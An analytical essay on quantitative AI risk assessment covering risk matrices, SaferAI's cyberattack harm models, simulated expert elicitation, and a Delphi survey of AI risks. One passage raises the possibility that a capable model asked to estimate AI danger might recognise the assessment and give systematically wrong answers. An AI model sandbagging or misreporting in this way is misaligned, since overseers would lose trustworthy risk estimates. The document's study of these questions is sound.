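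Likelihood bands may be too narrow to express how unsure assessors are about AI hazards. A band that spans a factor of ten suits someone who is unsure by about that much. Even Rasmussen's team, who had failure records for pumps and valves, set error bounds that reviewers found much too narrow. An honest assessor might be unsure which of four or five bands contains the chance that a model helps someone start a pandemic. The workbook allows several entries for one scenario, but the report card shows only the highest. Wisakanto and colleagues leave better ways of showing uncertainty, such as error bars, to future research.

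Nobody has validated the scores. Experts from high-risk industries reviewed the framework and liked its structure, but Wisakanto and colleagues report no test of whether two teams would give the same system the same score, and they warn that the results may not be perfectly reproducible. The project's website, PRA for AI, lists an alpha version from November 2024 as the current release and a detailed case study of a model as an upcoming feature.

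*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that three experts agreed little about the likelihood and severity of harm from an AI system's responses about mental health. Their agreement was 0.16 for likelihood and 0.19 for severity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes, mainly because they differed in clinical approach, so more careful rating would not have helped much. Comparing reasons, as PRA for AI requires, might narrow such differences. But AI risk assessors have a harder task, because they have to judge events several steps into the future, while these experts could read the responses they were rating.

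The framework deals better with models that change, because assessors record which version they examined and whether the results also apply to later ones. Wisakanto and colleagues want organisations to decide in advance what will trigger a new assessment, such as a major update or a newly discovered exploit. They concede that a deep assessment, which needs specialists from several fields, may be impractical when a decision is urgent.

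### Cox's results

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the best-known mathematical criticism of risk matrices, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs share a rating, so the matrix can't rank them, and some pairs are ranked in the wrong order.

Even a two-by-two grid shows the second problem. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and both scales are split at 0.5. A hazard rates "high" if both values are above 0.5, "medium" if one is, and "low" if neither is. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.51 and a severity of 0.01 rates medium, with an expected loss of 0.51 × 0.01 = 0.0051. A hazard at 0.49 on both scales rates low, but its expected loss is 0.24, about 47 times as large.

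The errors are worst when more severe hazards are less likely. Suppose that likelihood and severity add up to 0.75 for every hazard on this grid. Hazards in the low cell then have expected losses between 0.125 and 0.141, while those in the medium cells all have expected losses below 0.125. The grid therefore ranks every low hazard below every medium one when the order should be reversed, and a manager would do better by choosing at random. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. AI hazards probably follow this pattern to some extent, with many small incidents and a few very unlikely disasters.

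Cox also worked out which colour schemes avoid the worst errors. At a minimum, every hazard in a red cell should have a larger expected loss than every hazard in a green cell, so a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. Hazards with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a more severe hazard has the same expected loss only if it is less likely. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so a curve through the middle of a shared edge leaves part of the green cell above it, where expected losses are larger, and part of the red cell below it, where they are smaller.

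Cox added two more conditions. A small increase in both likelihood and severity should not take a hazard straight from green to red, and hazards with equal expected losses should have the same colour as far as the grid allows. With three colours, only one three-by-three grid meets all the conditions. Its left column and bottom row are green, its top right cell is red and the rest is yellow.

This is awkward for catastrophes because the bottom row, which holds the least likely hazards, is green even at the greatest severity. If the likelihood scale is divided at one third and two thirds, a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome is green. The theorem requires this because the lowest band also contains hazards with almost no chance of happening, and each cell can have only one colour.

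Official grids do not always meet Cox's conditions. The Australian Government's *Threshold assessment* for AI projects has a five-by-five grid on which an "almost certain" harm with "insignificant" consequences rates medium. Under Cox's conditions, every harm in the lowest severity column would rate low.

Wisakanto and colleagues avoid the worst of this by using much finer bands for small probabilities. Every hazard that rates 9 on their grid also has more expected deaths than any hazard that rates 0. But in the middle of the scale, a hazard with fewer expected deaths can get a higher rating. A 1 in 5 chance of 1,000 deaths, or 200 expected deaths, rates 7, while a 1 in 2,000 chance of 400 million deaths, or 200,000 expected deaths, rates only 6. Being especially careful about huge disasters can't justify this order, because it would be a reason to put the second hazard even further ahead.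 Risk level 6 covers hazards with 5 to 500,000 expected deaths.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) uses faults like these to argue for fully quantitative assessment, with numerical ranges and probability distributions. That would remove the ranking errors caused by the grid, but it would not supply the missing data or make a bad guess about the chance of an attack any more accurate.

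### The top band and the missing total

The highest severity band in PRA for AI starts at 500 million deaths and has no upper limit. A war that killed one person in 16 would therefore score the same as human extinction if the two were equally likely. Many people think extinction is far more than 16 times as bad, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. Adding a separate band for extinction would be a simple fix. California's law is coarser, with a single threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, so it puts a million deaths and extinction in the same category.

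The total is harder to fix. Suppose an assessor finds 1,000 separate ways in which a system could cause human extinction, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1/100

Each of these hazards rates 7, so the report card shows a 7. A single hazard with a probability of 1 in 100 would be on the line between 8 and 9. The rating depends on how finely the assessor divides the problem. A company could lower its score by splitting one broad scenario into many narrow ones. Careful assessors could do the same by accident, since the workbook calls for detailed scenarios and more detail makes each scenario less likely.

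Wisakanto and colleagues rightly report the highest score rather than the average, which would let many small risks hide a large one. Adding the probabilities could count the same danger more than once, because their categories overlap on purpose and a danger can appear under several aspects. Scenarios can also share a cause, like the two reactor valves, which makes the chance that at least one happens lower than the sum. For overlapping pathways, the paper suggests Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows, where each variable's probability depends on the variables pointing to it. Until someone builds such a network for a system, readers can get a rough idea of the total from the table that counts scenarios in each cell.

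### How people read a matrix

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, with 2,699 people in total, on how well the public understands these grids. Participants saw flood risks either on a grid or in a short paragraph, then answered questions such as which of two risks a precaution had reduced more. In the first experiment, people shown a standard matrix scored 7.6 out of 18 on the harder questions and those shown the paragraph scored 7.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

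The numbers on the scales mattered much more. Each step meant a fivefold increase. In the second experiment, people who saw the steps labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 scored 7.6, and those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 scored 10.4. Professional risk assessors may do better than the public, but PRA for AI uses the less helpful kind of label. Its severity levels run from 1 to 6, although the top of the fifth band is over 100 times its bottom, and a reader could easily think a risk level of 8 is only slightly worse than a 7. Showing the actual thresholds on the grid would probably help.

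People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale when they choose a category, which is known as centring bias. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, listed it as a known problem in its summary of a review of 30 oil-industry papers that promote matrices. Catastrophic risks belong at the ends, with very low likelihood and very high severity, so this bias would tend to move them towards the middle on both scales.

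Defenders of the matrix see it mainly as an aid to discussion. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, wrote that it keeps a workshop focused, draws attention to the most important risks and presents complicated data concisely. He thinks the argument it provokes is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. In reply to Cox, Talbot objected that critics study poorly defined matrices apart from the information people put into them.

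Better definitions help. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives an example of a fully quantitative band, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year at one site, which is much harder to misunderstand than a word like "remote". But PRA for AI also uses numerical bands, and its grid still puts some hazards in the wrong order. Talbot's defence therefore works for a meeting that has to decide what to look at first, but not for a regulator who wants to know whether a system rated 6 is safer than one rated 7.

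### Capability thresholds and risk tiers

The safety frameworks of companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI rely mainly on capability thresholds. A threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, and the company commits to stronger safeguards once a model can do it. These thresholds, like the capability tiers in the EU's Code of Practice, are ordered categories too, but they have no separate scale for likelihood.

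With a capability threshold, a company can test what a model can do before releasing it, without estimating how many people will try to misuse it. It can also repeat the test on the next model, so the result need not go out of date as a long assessment can. But capability is only one part of risk. A model is more dangerous if anyone can download it than if only vetted users have access, yet the capability threshold is the same in both cases.

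Wisakanto and colleagues object that the companies' categories are too coarse to show how severe a risk is, concentrate on misuse and a few technical abilities, and lack numerical limits. Passing a test is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a model that doesn't show the ability may still have it if the testers didn't find the right way to bring it out. Ziosi and colleagues argue more broadly that new safety practices for advanced AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it.

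In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened experts to discuss how to set risk tiers for advanced AI. The convening, which led to a paper co-written by Wisakanto, favoured quantitative tiers where modelling is possible. Two systems with almost the same risk can still fall on different sides of a numerical boundary, but a regulator who has the underlying numbers can see how close a system is to the boundary and combine its risk with others.

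## Nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Numerical risk tiers are useful only if someone can produce the numbers. In December 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, tried to do this for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, each of which estimates the annual harm in dollars from one kind of attacker, with and without AI. The attackers range from an amateur who redirects a small firm's invoice payments to a state agency that steals missile designs. In between are ransomware gangs, who lock up a company's data and demand payment, and groups that cut off a region's electricity.

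Cybercrime is a sensible place to start because it happens every day and leaves some records. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the method, proposes the same approach for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, where there is far less evidence.

### Four factors and a dollar figure

Each risk model multiplies four quantities:

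annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

One scenario concerns ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. The estimates without AI were 10 criminal groups each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million of damage per success. That comes to 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of harm a year. Four-fifths of the damage is the victim's recovery costs, and the rest is ransom.

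As in PRA for AI, the probability is itself a product of conditional steps. Murray and colleagues divided the attack into steps using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed that the attacker must succeed at every step:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂|s₁) × P(s₃|s₂) × … × P(sₙ|sₙ₋₁)

Each probability depends only on the step before, because an attacker who has got that far must have passed all the earlier steps too. In this scenario nine steps could fail, and their estimated probabilities of success were between 50% and 90%:

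0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.064

When an attack has many steps, a small change in the chance of success at each step greatly changes the chance that the whole attack succeeds. An attacker with an 80% chance at each of ten steps completes all ten 11% of the time. With a 90% chance at each step, the attacker completes them 35% of the time. An AI system that makes every step slightly more reliable can therefore triple the number of successful attacks. An analyst who overestimates the chance of success at each step by the same amount will also overestimate the number of successful attacks by a factor of three.

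The data behind the baseline are patchy because criminals don't publish their failures and many victims don't disclose attacks. To estimate the average ransom, Murray and colleagues took a payment of $106,000 from one survey and multiplied it by about five, because in an earlier survey the mean demand was about five times the median. They then assumed that 30% of victims pay, although the share was 56% in one of their sources.

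They checked the result by scaling their figures up to everyone who carries out ransomware attacks as a partner of the larger gangs, which implies about $600 million in ransoms a year. Victims worldwide paid $813 million in 2024, by one estimate. The agreement is reassuring about the ransom total but is little evidence for the separate factors, since twice as many attempts with half the success rate would give the same total.

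### From test scores to ranges of harm

To estimate what AI adds, the modellers used two tests as measures of an AI system's ability. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which the modellers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For each factor, an expert looked at the hardest task that a hypothetical AI system could solve and estimated the factor for attackers who had that system.

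The result converts scores on the two tests into estimated harm in dollars. When a new AI model comes out, anyone can run the tests and look up the estimate without bringing the experts back. This was meant to keep assessments from going out of date before they are finished.

But AI systems don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty, so Murray and colleagues needed a rule for placing them on the scale. The best BountyBench result they knew of came from an OpenAI system that had found five of the flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 for difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, even though it had failed number 1 and solved number 41.

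Some of the tests are also only loosely related to the factors they are used to estimate. The modellers used Cybench to estimate the chance that a victim pays, partly because it includes cryptography puzzles and the quality of the encryption may affect negotiations. Many of the experts found it hard to infer skill at extortion from puzzle-solving.

Every estimate comes with a range, and the modellers combined the ranges by random sampling (Monte Carlo simulation). The computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and records the result. It does this 100,000 times.

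For ransomware attackers using the AI of late 2025, multiplying the most likely values for the nine steps gives an 11% chance of success. Sampling gives a most likely chance of 1.6%, because a low draw on any one step reduces the whole product. The table shows the most likely values for this scenario, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. The last column describes an AI system that can solve even the hardest tasks the experts considered, which Murray and colleagues call the "saturated" case.

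| Quantity | AI of late 2025 | AI that saturates both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Annual harm | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The upper figure for harm in late 2025 is about 200 times the lower one. This range covers only epistemic uncertainty about the average year and leaves out chance variation between years, so $1.7 billion is not the loss to expect in the worst year out of twenty. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, enormous losses may account for much of the expected damage and that experts are bad at judging them intuitively. They suggest modelling these losses, which matter most to anyone worried about catastrophe, separately in future.

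### Nine experts and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The study used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a modified Delphi method. Each expert first worked alone and, for every question, gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by forecasters with strong track records, and each made a second set of estimates alone.

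*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which reports an earlier pilot, explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. The experts don't have to agree, and the analysts combine their final answers mathematically. The pilot covered a single step, in which a criminal group tries to create and deploy malware. The organisers told the experts that the chance of success was 25% without AI. The experts thought this would rise to between 30% and 35% with the AI of the time, and to between 40% and 65% with a system that had saturated Cybench. The organisers had to discard the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

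The full study took much more work. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability for a single scenario, or 50 estimates per round, so the nine experts did only the ransomware scenario for smaller firms. To save time, they also skipped any step that attackers already passed at least 85% of the time. The four skipped steps together cap the chance of success at about 59%, however good the AI becomes.

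In the workshop, some experts thought AI would bring in new criminals by making up for their lack of technical skill. Others replied that the real barriers were money, contacts and reputation, and that one ransomware organisation had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about whether gangs that could attack more often would want to, since more attacks attract more police attention. Better tests of hacking ability would not resolve either disagreement.

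Some answers were careless. One expert estimated that a factor with AI would be a third of its value without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI. You would expect experts to allow for being wrong by giving wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, but they differed in how consistently they did this. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38.

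For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced people with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts, including a specialist in network defence and a former intelligence analyst. The simulated experts answered only once, because a second round made little difference, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) argues for using language models as simulated experts. The models are trained on a huge amount of technical literature and have shown some skill at forecasting, so they may be able to give useful estimates, and they are cheap enough to use widely. SaferAI could test this on the one scenario that both human and simulated experts had estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their estimates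 of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

The model multiplies these quantities, so the differences compound. If the simulated estimates of actors, attempts and damage are each half the human ones, the estimated harm is an eighth as large. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increases total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten.

Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues suspect that the simulated estimates are too low, since they resemble those of the more conservative human experts. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI system, which was a mistake, because the prompt had told them that it could do everything the weaker one could. They agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they are right. All five are the same language model given different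 job descriptions, so their errors probably have a shared cause, like the failures of identical valves in a reactor.

The expert workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported in 2026 raised the further problem that using AI models to estimate the danger of AI models is circular. A more capable model might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and give systematically wrong answers. SaferAI's results show no sign of this, but the possibility is a good reason not to rely on simulated experts alone as AI models improve.

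### Seven increases and two decreases

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm. The largest proportional rise was for amateurs who send fraudulent emails, because AI could already write personalised messages and research the targets. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. None of the four factors was the main driver across all scenarios.

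In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI reduced the expected harm. The simulated experts argued that the tools of the time would hinder these attackers and sometimes mislead them. That could happen for a while, but a competent spy agency can stop using a tool that doesn't help, which the simulated experts partly acknowledged.

The decreases may be partly an artefact of the ranges. For quantities, the modellers fitted a distribution whose mean depends on its lowest value *a*, most likely value *m* and highest value *b*:

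mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $15 million. The mean is (1 + 8 + 15)/6, or $4 million. A simulated expert then decides that AI makes attacks worse and raises the most likely value to $2.2 million, but gives a narrower range of $1 million to $4 million. The new mean is (1 + 8.8 + 4)/6, or $2.3 million, so the modeled mean damage falls by more than 40% despite the expert's view.

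The numbers in this example are invented, but Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. These ranges also lowered some individual factors in scenarios where the total went up, so the increases in those totals are probably too small.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can still help with relative questions, such as which risks to deal with first. Defenders of reactor risk assessment say much the same about their totals. But the narrow ranges may have turned an increase into a decrease in two of the nine scenarios, so comparisons between scenarios need checking too. I put more trust in comparisons within the ransomware scenario for smaller firms, where there are human estimates to compare.

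### Attackers who can see the defence

Counter-terrorism analysts have long used the formula at the centre of these models. After 2001, analysts working for the US Department of Homeland Security ranked targets by multiplying threat (the likelihood of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage). SaferAI's formula is the same, except that it splits threat into actors and attempts.

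Cox, the critic of risk matrices, also objected to the formula in a separate 2008 article. One of his objections was that the three terms are not independent, because attackers prefer targets that are both easy to hit and worth hitting. Another was that a ranking based on the product doesn't tell a defender how to spend money, because the threat to one target depends on how well the others are protected.

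Suppose criminals make 100 attacks a year, all by route A, which works 20% of the time. Route B works 15% of the time, so nobody uses it. Each success costs $1 million, for a total of $20 million a year. A defender strengthens route A until only 2% of attacks get through. With fixed attack frequencies, the model predicts that harm will fall to $2 million a year. But the criminals notice, switch to route B and cause $15 million of harm a year. The defender has reduced harm by 25% instead of the predicted 90%.

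Cox and the operations researcher Gerald Brown took the argument further in a 2011 article on terrorism, arguing that a defender's probabilities can mislead even if the defender's experts are unbiased and perfectly calibrated, because attackers act on their own information. For example, if one of ten similar buildings has a broken lock, a defender who doesn't know which one will correctly say that a burglar has a 10% chance of getting into a randomly chosen building. But a burglar who checks all ten doors first has a chance close to 100%.

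SaferAI's models avoid some of this. In the ransomware scenario, the first probability applies to firms that the attackers have already found to be vulnerable, so the search for weak targets is already accounted for. The numbers of actors and attempts can also rise as AI improves, instead of staying at their historical levels. But the nine scenarios are modelled separately, so a gang that meets better defences in one can't move to another. The models also assume that defenders don't react to AI at all. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers probably adopt AI faster. That may hold for a year or two, but it is a poor assumption for a conversion table that is supposed to last.

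One reply to Brown and Cox is to use game theory, which models the attacker's choice instead of assigning it a probability. The defender chooses the protection that makes the attacker's best remaining option as weak as possible. In the example, the defender cut the success rate of route A by 18 percentage points. If each point costs the same on either route, the money is best spent bringing both routes down to 8.5%. Harm is then $8.5 million whichever route the criminals choose, compared with $15 million when all the money goes on route A.

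This assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants and that the attacker calculates well. In 2009 the statisticians David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed a compromise called adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender models the attacker's decision but treats the attacker's goals and beliefs as uncertain. A computer draws many possible attackers, works out what each would do against a given defence, and counts the results. If 70 of the 100 attacks would switch to route B and the other 30 would stop, defending only route A leaves an expected harm of $10.5 million. The analyst still gets a probability for each kind of attack, but it changes with the defence.

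I think this convincingly answers the logical objection, but it requires more numbers that nobody has measured. It should work best for ransomware gangs, because they mostly want money and analysts can roughly estimate their costs and income. It would be much harder to apply to a state planning sabotage or a lone person who wants to cause a pandemic.

### The saturated case arrives

When SaferAI published its study, an AI system that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks was still hypothetical. The researchers had set the current level using Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could solve roughly half of them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to the website AI World, its system card (the safety report released with a model) called Cybench saturated and "no longer useful for tracking capability progression". *Section 3*, an online summary of the system card for the later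 Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model solved all 35 of the tasks Anthropic ran, at the first attempt.

For BountyBench the evidence is less direct. The best score in SaferAI's study was 12.5%, and the researchers warned at the time that the public leaderboard was missing newer models. But they used the part of the test in which an AI system has to find flaws in real software, and AI has become much better at that. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that an AI model first discovered a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and that through most of 2025 the number of reported discoveries was in the single or double digits. Opus 4.6 then found over 500, and Anthropic says Mythos has found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system.

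Progress on longer tasks has also sped up. The UK's AI Security Institute measures the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete reliably. It first estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months, then in February 2026 revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have substantially exceeded even the faster trend. So AI has reached the saturated case on Cybench and very probably on BountyBench.

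Any AI model stronger than Mythos Preview gets the same score on Cybench and therefore the same estimated harm in the conversion table. Murray and colleagues had hoped that linking harm to test scores would make their models "more future-proof", but the Cybench half of the table reached its limit in about two months. They can replace the tests with harder ones, but then they need a new set of expert estimates.

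The arrival of the capability doesn't mean that the estimated harm has arrived too, because SaferAI assumed that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI system. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to trusted cyber defenders. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that attackers get access. This should apply only to the additional harm, since criminals without AI don't stop attacking. If *U* is the factor by which AI multiplies the harm and *q* is the share of attackers who have it, then:

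harm = baseline × [1 + q(U − 1)]

If AI triples the harm an attacker does but only a quarter of attackers can use it, total harm rises by 50%. But that share, *q*, can change quickly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that by June 2026 people were pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. One company's restrictions achieve little once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere.

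Researchers can in principle now begin to check the forecasts, which Murray and colleagues argue is an advantage of using numbers. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and real losses don't change, something must be wrong with the model. Smaller predictions are harder to test. In the simulated estimates for ransomware, the most likely annual harm roughly doubles between late 2025 and saturation. But in one of the surveys behind the baseline, the average ransom payment halved in a single year, so ordinary variation could easily hide a doubling. The human experts expected a much larger increase, which should be visible if attackers do have access to the AI.

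### A network for setting limits

A regulator may care less about average harm than about whether an AI model has crossed a set threshold. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that most AI companies define such thresholds by describing capabilities in words. Microsoft, for instance, refers to "meaningful uplift" to an attacker's abilities. Magic, a smaller developer, gave more specific criteria, including a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure.

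Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to turn these descriptions into measurable probabilities. A regulator could then set a rule such as "no release if there is more than a 5% chance that annual losses from phishing rise by $1 billion". (The figures are mine, since the paper illustrates the method with phishing but doesn't propose a definitive threshold.)

SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but very simple ones, essentially a chain of attack steps connected to the test scores. They can give the overall chance that an attack succeeds, but not, for example, how likely one step is to succeed if another fails. The network for thresholds is broader. It can include defences such as email filters as variables, and analysts can update it with new evidence from tests or real attacks.

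This makes it somewhat better suited to modelling an adversary. But the arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop, so the network can't represent attackers and defenders responding to each other. The number of probabilities to estimate also grows very quickly. A yes-or-no variable that depends on three other yes-or-no variables needs 8 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Analysts have very little data for any of these.

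### Hidden correlations and missing scenarios

SaferAI's models need fewer estimates partly because they ignore most connections between the factors. In a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of the modellers called independence "a limiting assumption", but said that dropping it would mean asking experts to estimate even more parameters, and doubted that the benefit would be worth it. The 2026 workshop paper shows how quickly the number of possible correlations between pairs of parameters grows, from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten.

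But the workshop paper also points out that AI skills tend to improve together. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and AI will give attackers either a 0.7 or a 0.9 chance of success at each, with both values equally likely. If the values are independent across steps, the average chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If one general ability determines all ten, the chance is either 3% or 35%, averaging 19%. Ignoring the connection nearly halves the estimate of expected harm and hides the 35% case. SaferAI reduces this error by tying many of the steps to the same test scores and by drawing all the values in each sample from one expert. These measures don't remove the uncertainty about what a given score means for real attackers, which probably affects several steps at once.

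Validation is harder still, because there are no past AI catastrophes to test the risk models against. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual parts of the models. A company could give novices a hacking task, let half of them use an AI model, and compare the difference in success between the two groups with the experts' estimate for that step. We would learn a lot about amateurs this way, but nobody can run the same trial on a state intelligence agency.

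The workshop participants also warned that such models may give only lower bounds on the total risk, because any set of scenarios leaves some out. SaferAI chose its nine partly because similar attacks had been common in the past, and Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach. Omitting scenarios lowers the total, but assuming that every attacker has full access to AI and that defenders don't respond raises the estimates. A regulator therefore couldn't treat the sum of the nine figures as either a true lower bound or a safe upper limit.

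A partial estimate may be good enough for choosing which defences to fund, especially if several different models rank the defences in the same order. Jackson and colleagues recommend building a collection of different models, as climate scientists do. They also report general agreement that estimates should be updated when new evidence appears, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, and not only on a fixed schedule. Under that rule, SaferAI's estimates were due for revision by February 2026.

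## A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

SaferAI's nine human experts studied only one kind of cyberattack. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts judged 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. These figures are very high, and they depend a lot on what the panel took "catastrophic" to mean.

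### The panel and its questions

The researchers, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, emailed experts from a database, asked them to suggest colleagues, posted a self-nomination form, and approached professional networks. Anyone with two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions on AI risk could qualify. Of the 826 people they invited through the first two routes, 163 completed the survey. Most panellists worked at universities or other research organisations, and nine worked at leading AI companies.

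Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk probably worry about it more than most. Panellists also rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in, so 163 people rated lack of transparency but only 34 rated environmental harm. This stops climate specialists from guessing about malware, but it may also raise the ratings, because people who specialise in a danger tend to take it seriously.

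The field is also small. Many panellists became co-authors of the paper, and its author list includes Malcolm Murray, who led SaferAI's cyber models, and Marta Ziosi, whose work on risk management appears earlier. Agreement between studies in this field is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the researchers were unconnected.

For each risk, panellists spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity for the five years to September 2030, under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they feared that a detail such as a share of GDP would influence the answers. Panellists may therefore have imagined quite different policies.

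The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them. Between rounds, panellists saw charts of the group's answers, other people's anonymous comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. The survey pre-filled each panellist's earlier answers, so keeping them took no effort.

The paper gives no figures for how far the answers moved, although the data are public. Some panellists mentioned changes in their published comments on a separate set of questions about who is vulnerable to each risk. After reading other people's reasons, one panellist changed their rating of schools from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to the risks of many AI agents interacting. Another rated every group as at least highly vulnerable to false information, and kept that rating despite knowing it might not be the consensus.

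### The results

The table shows the average chance of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
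| False information | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with skills such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10%: three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

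The intervals are narrower than anyone's real uncertainty about AI because they show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. With 10,000 panellists, the intervals would shrink to almost nothing even if nobody knew any more about the future.

An average can also hide disagreement. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 90%, the average is 10.8%, although nearly everyone thinks the risk is small. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a page from a forecasting textbook, warns that extreme values can distort the final forecast. This is a concern here because Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

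### A million deaths or $100 billion

The severity scale covered ten areas of harm, including privacy and the environment. Three of them give a good idea of the whole.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
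| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

The bottom row treats a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion as equally severe, or $100,000 per death. PRA for AI, the workbook of likelihood and severity bands, mostly uses about $10 million per death. At that rate, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold. A loss of $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, which would only be "severe" in the deaths column.

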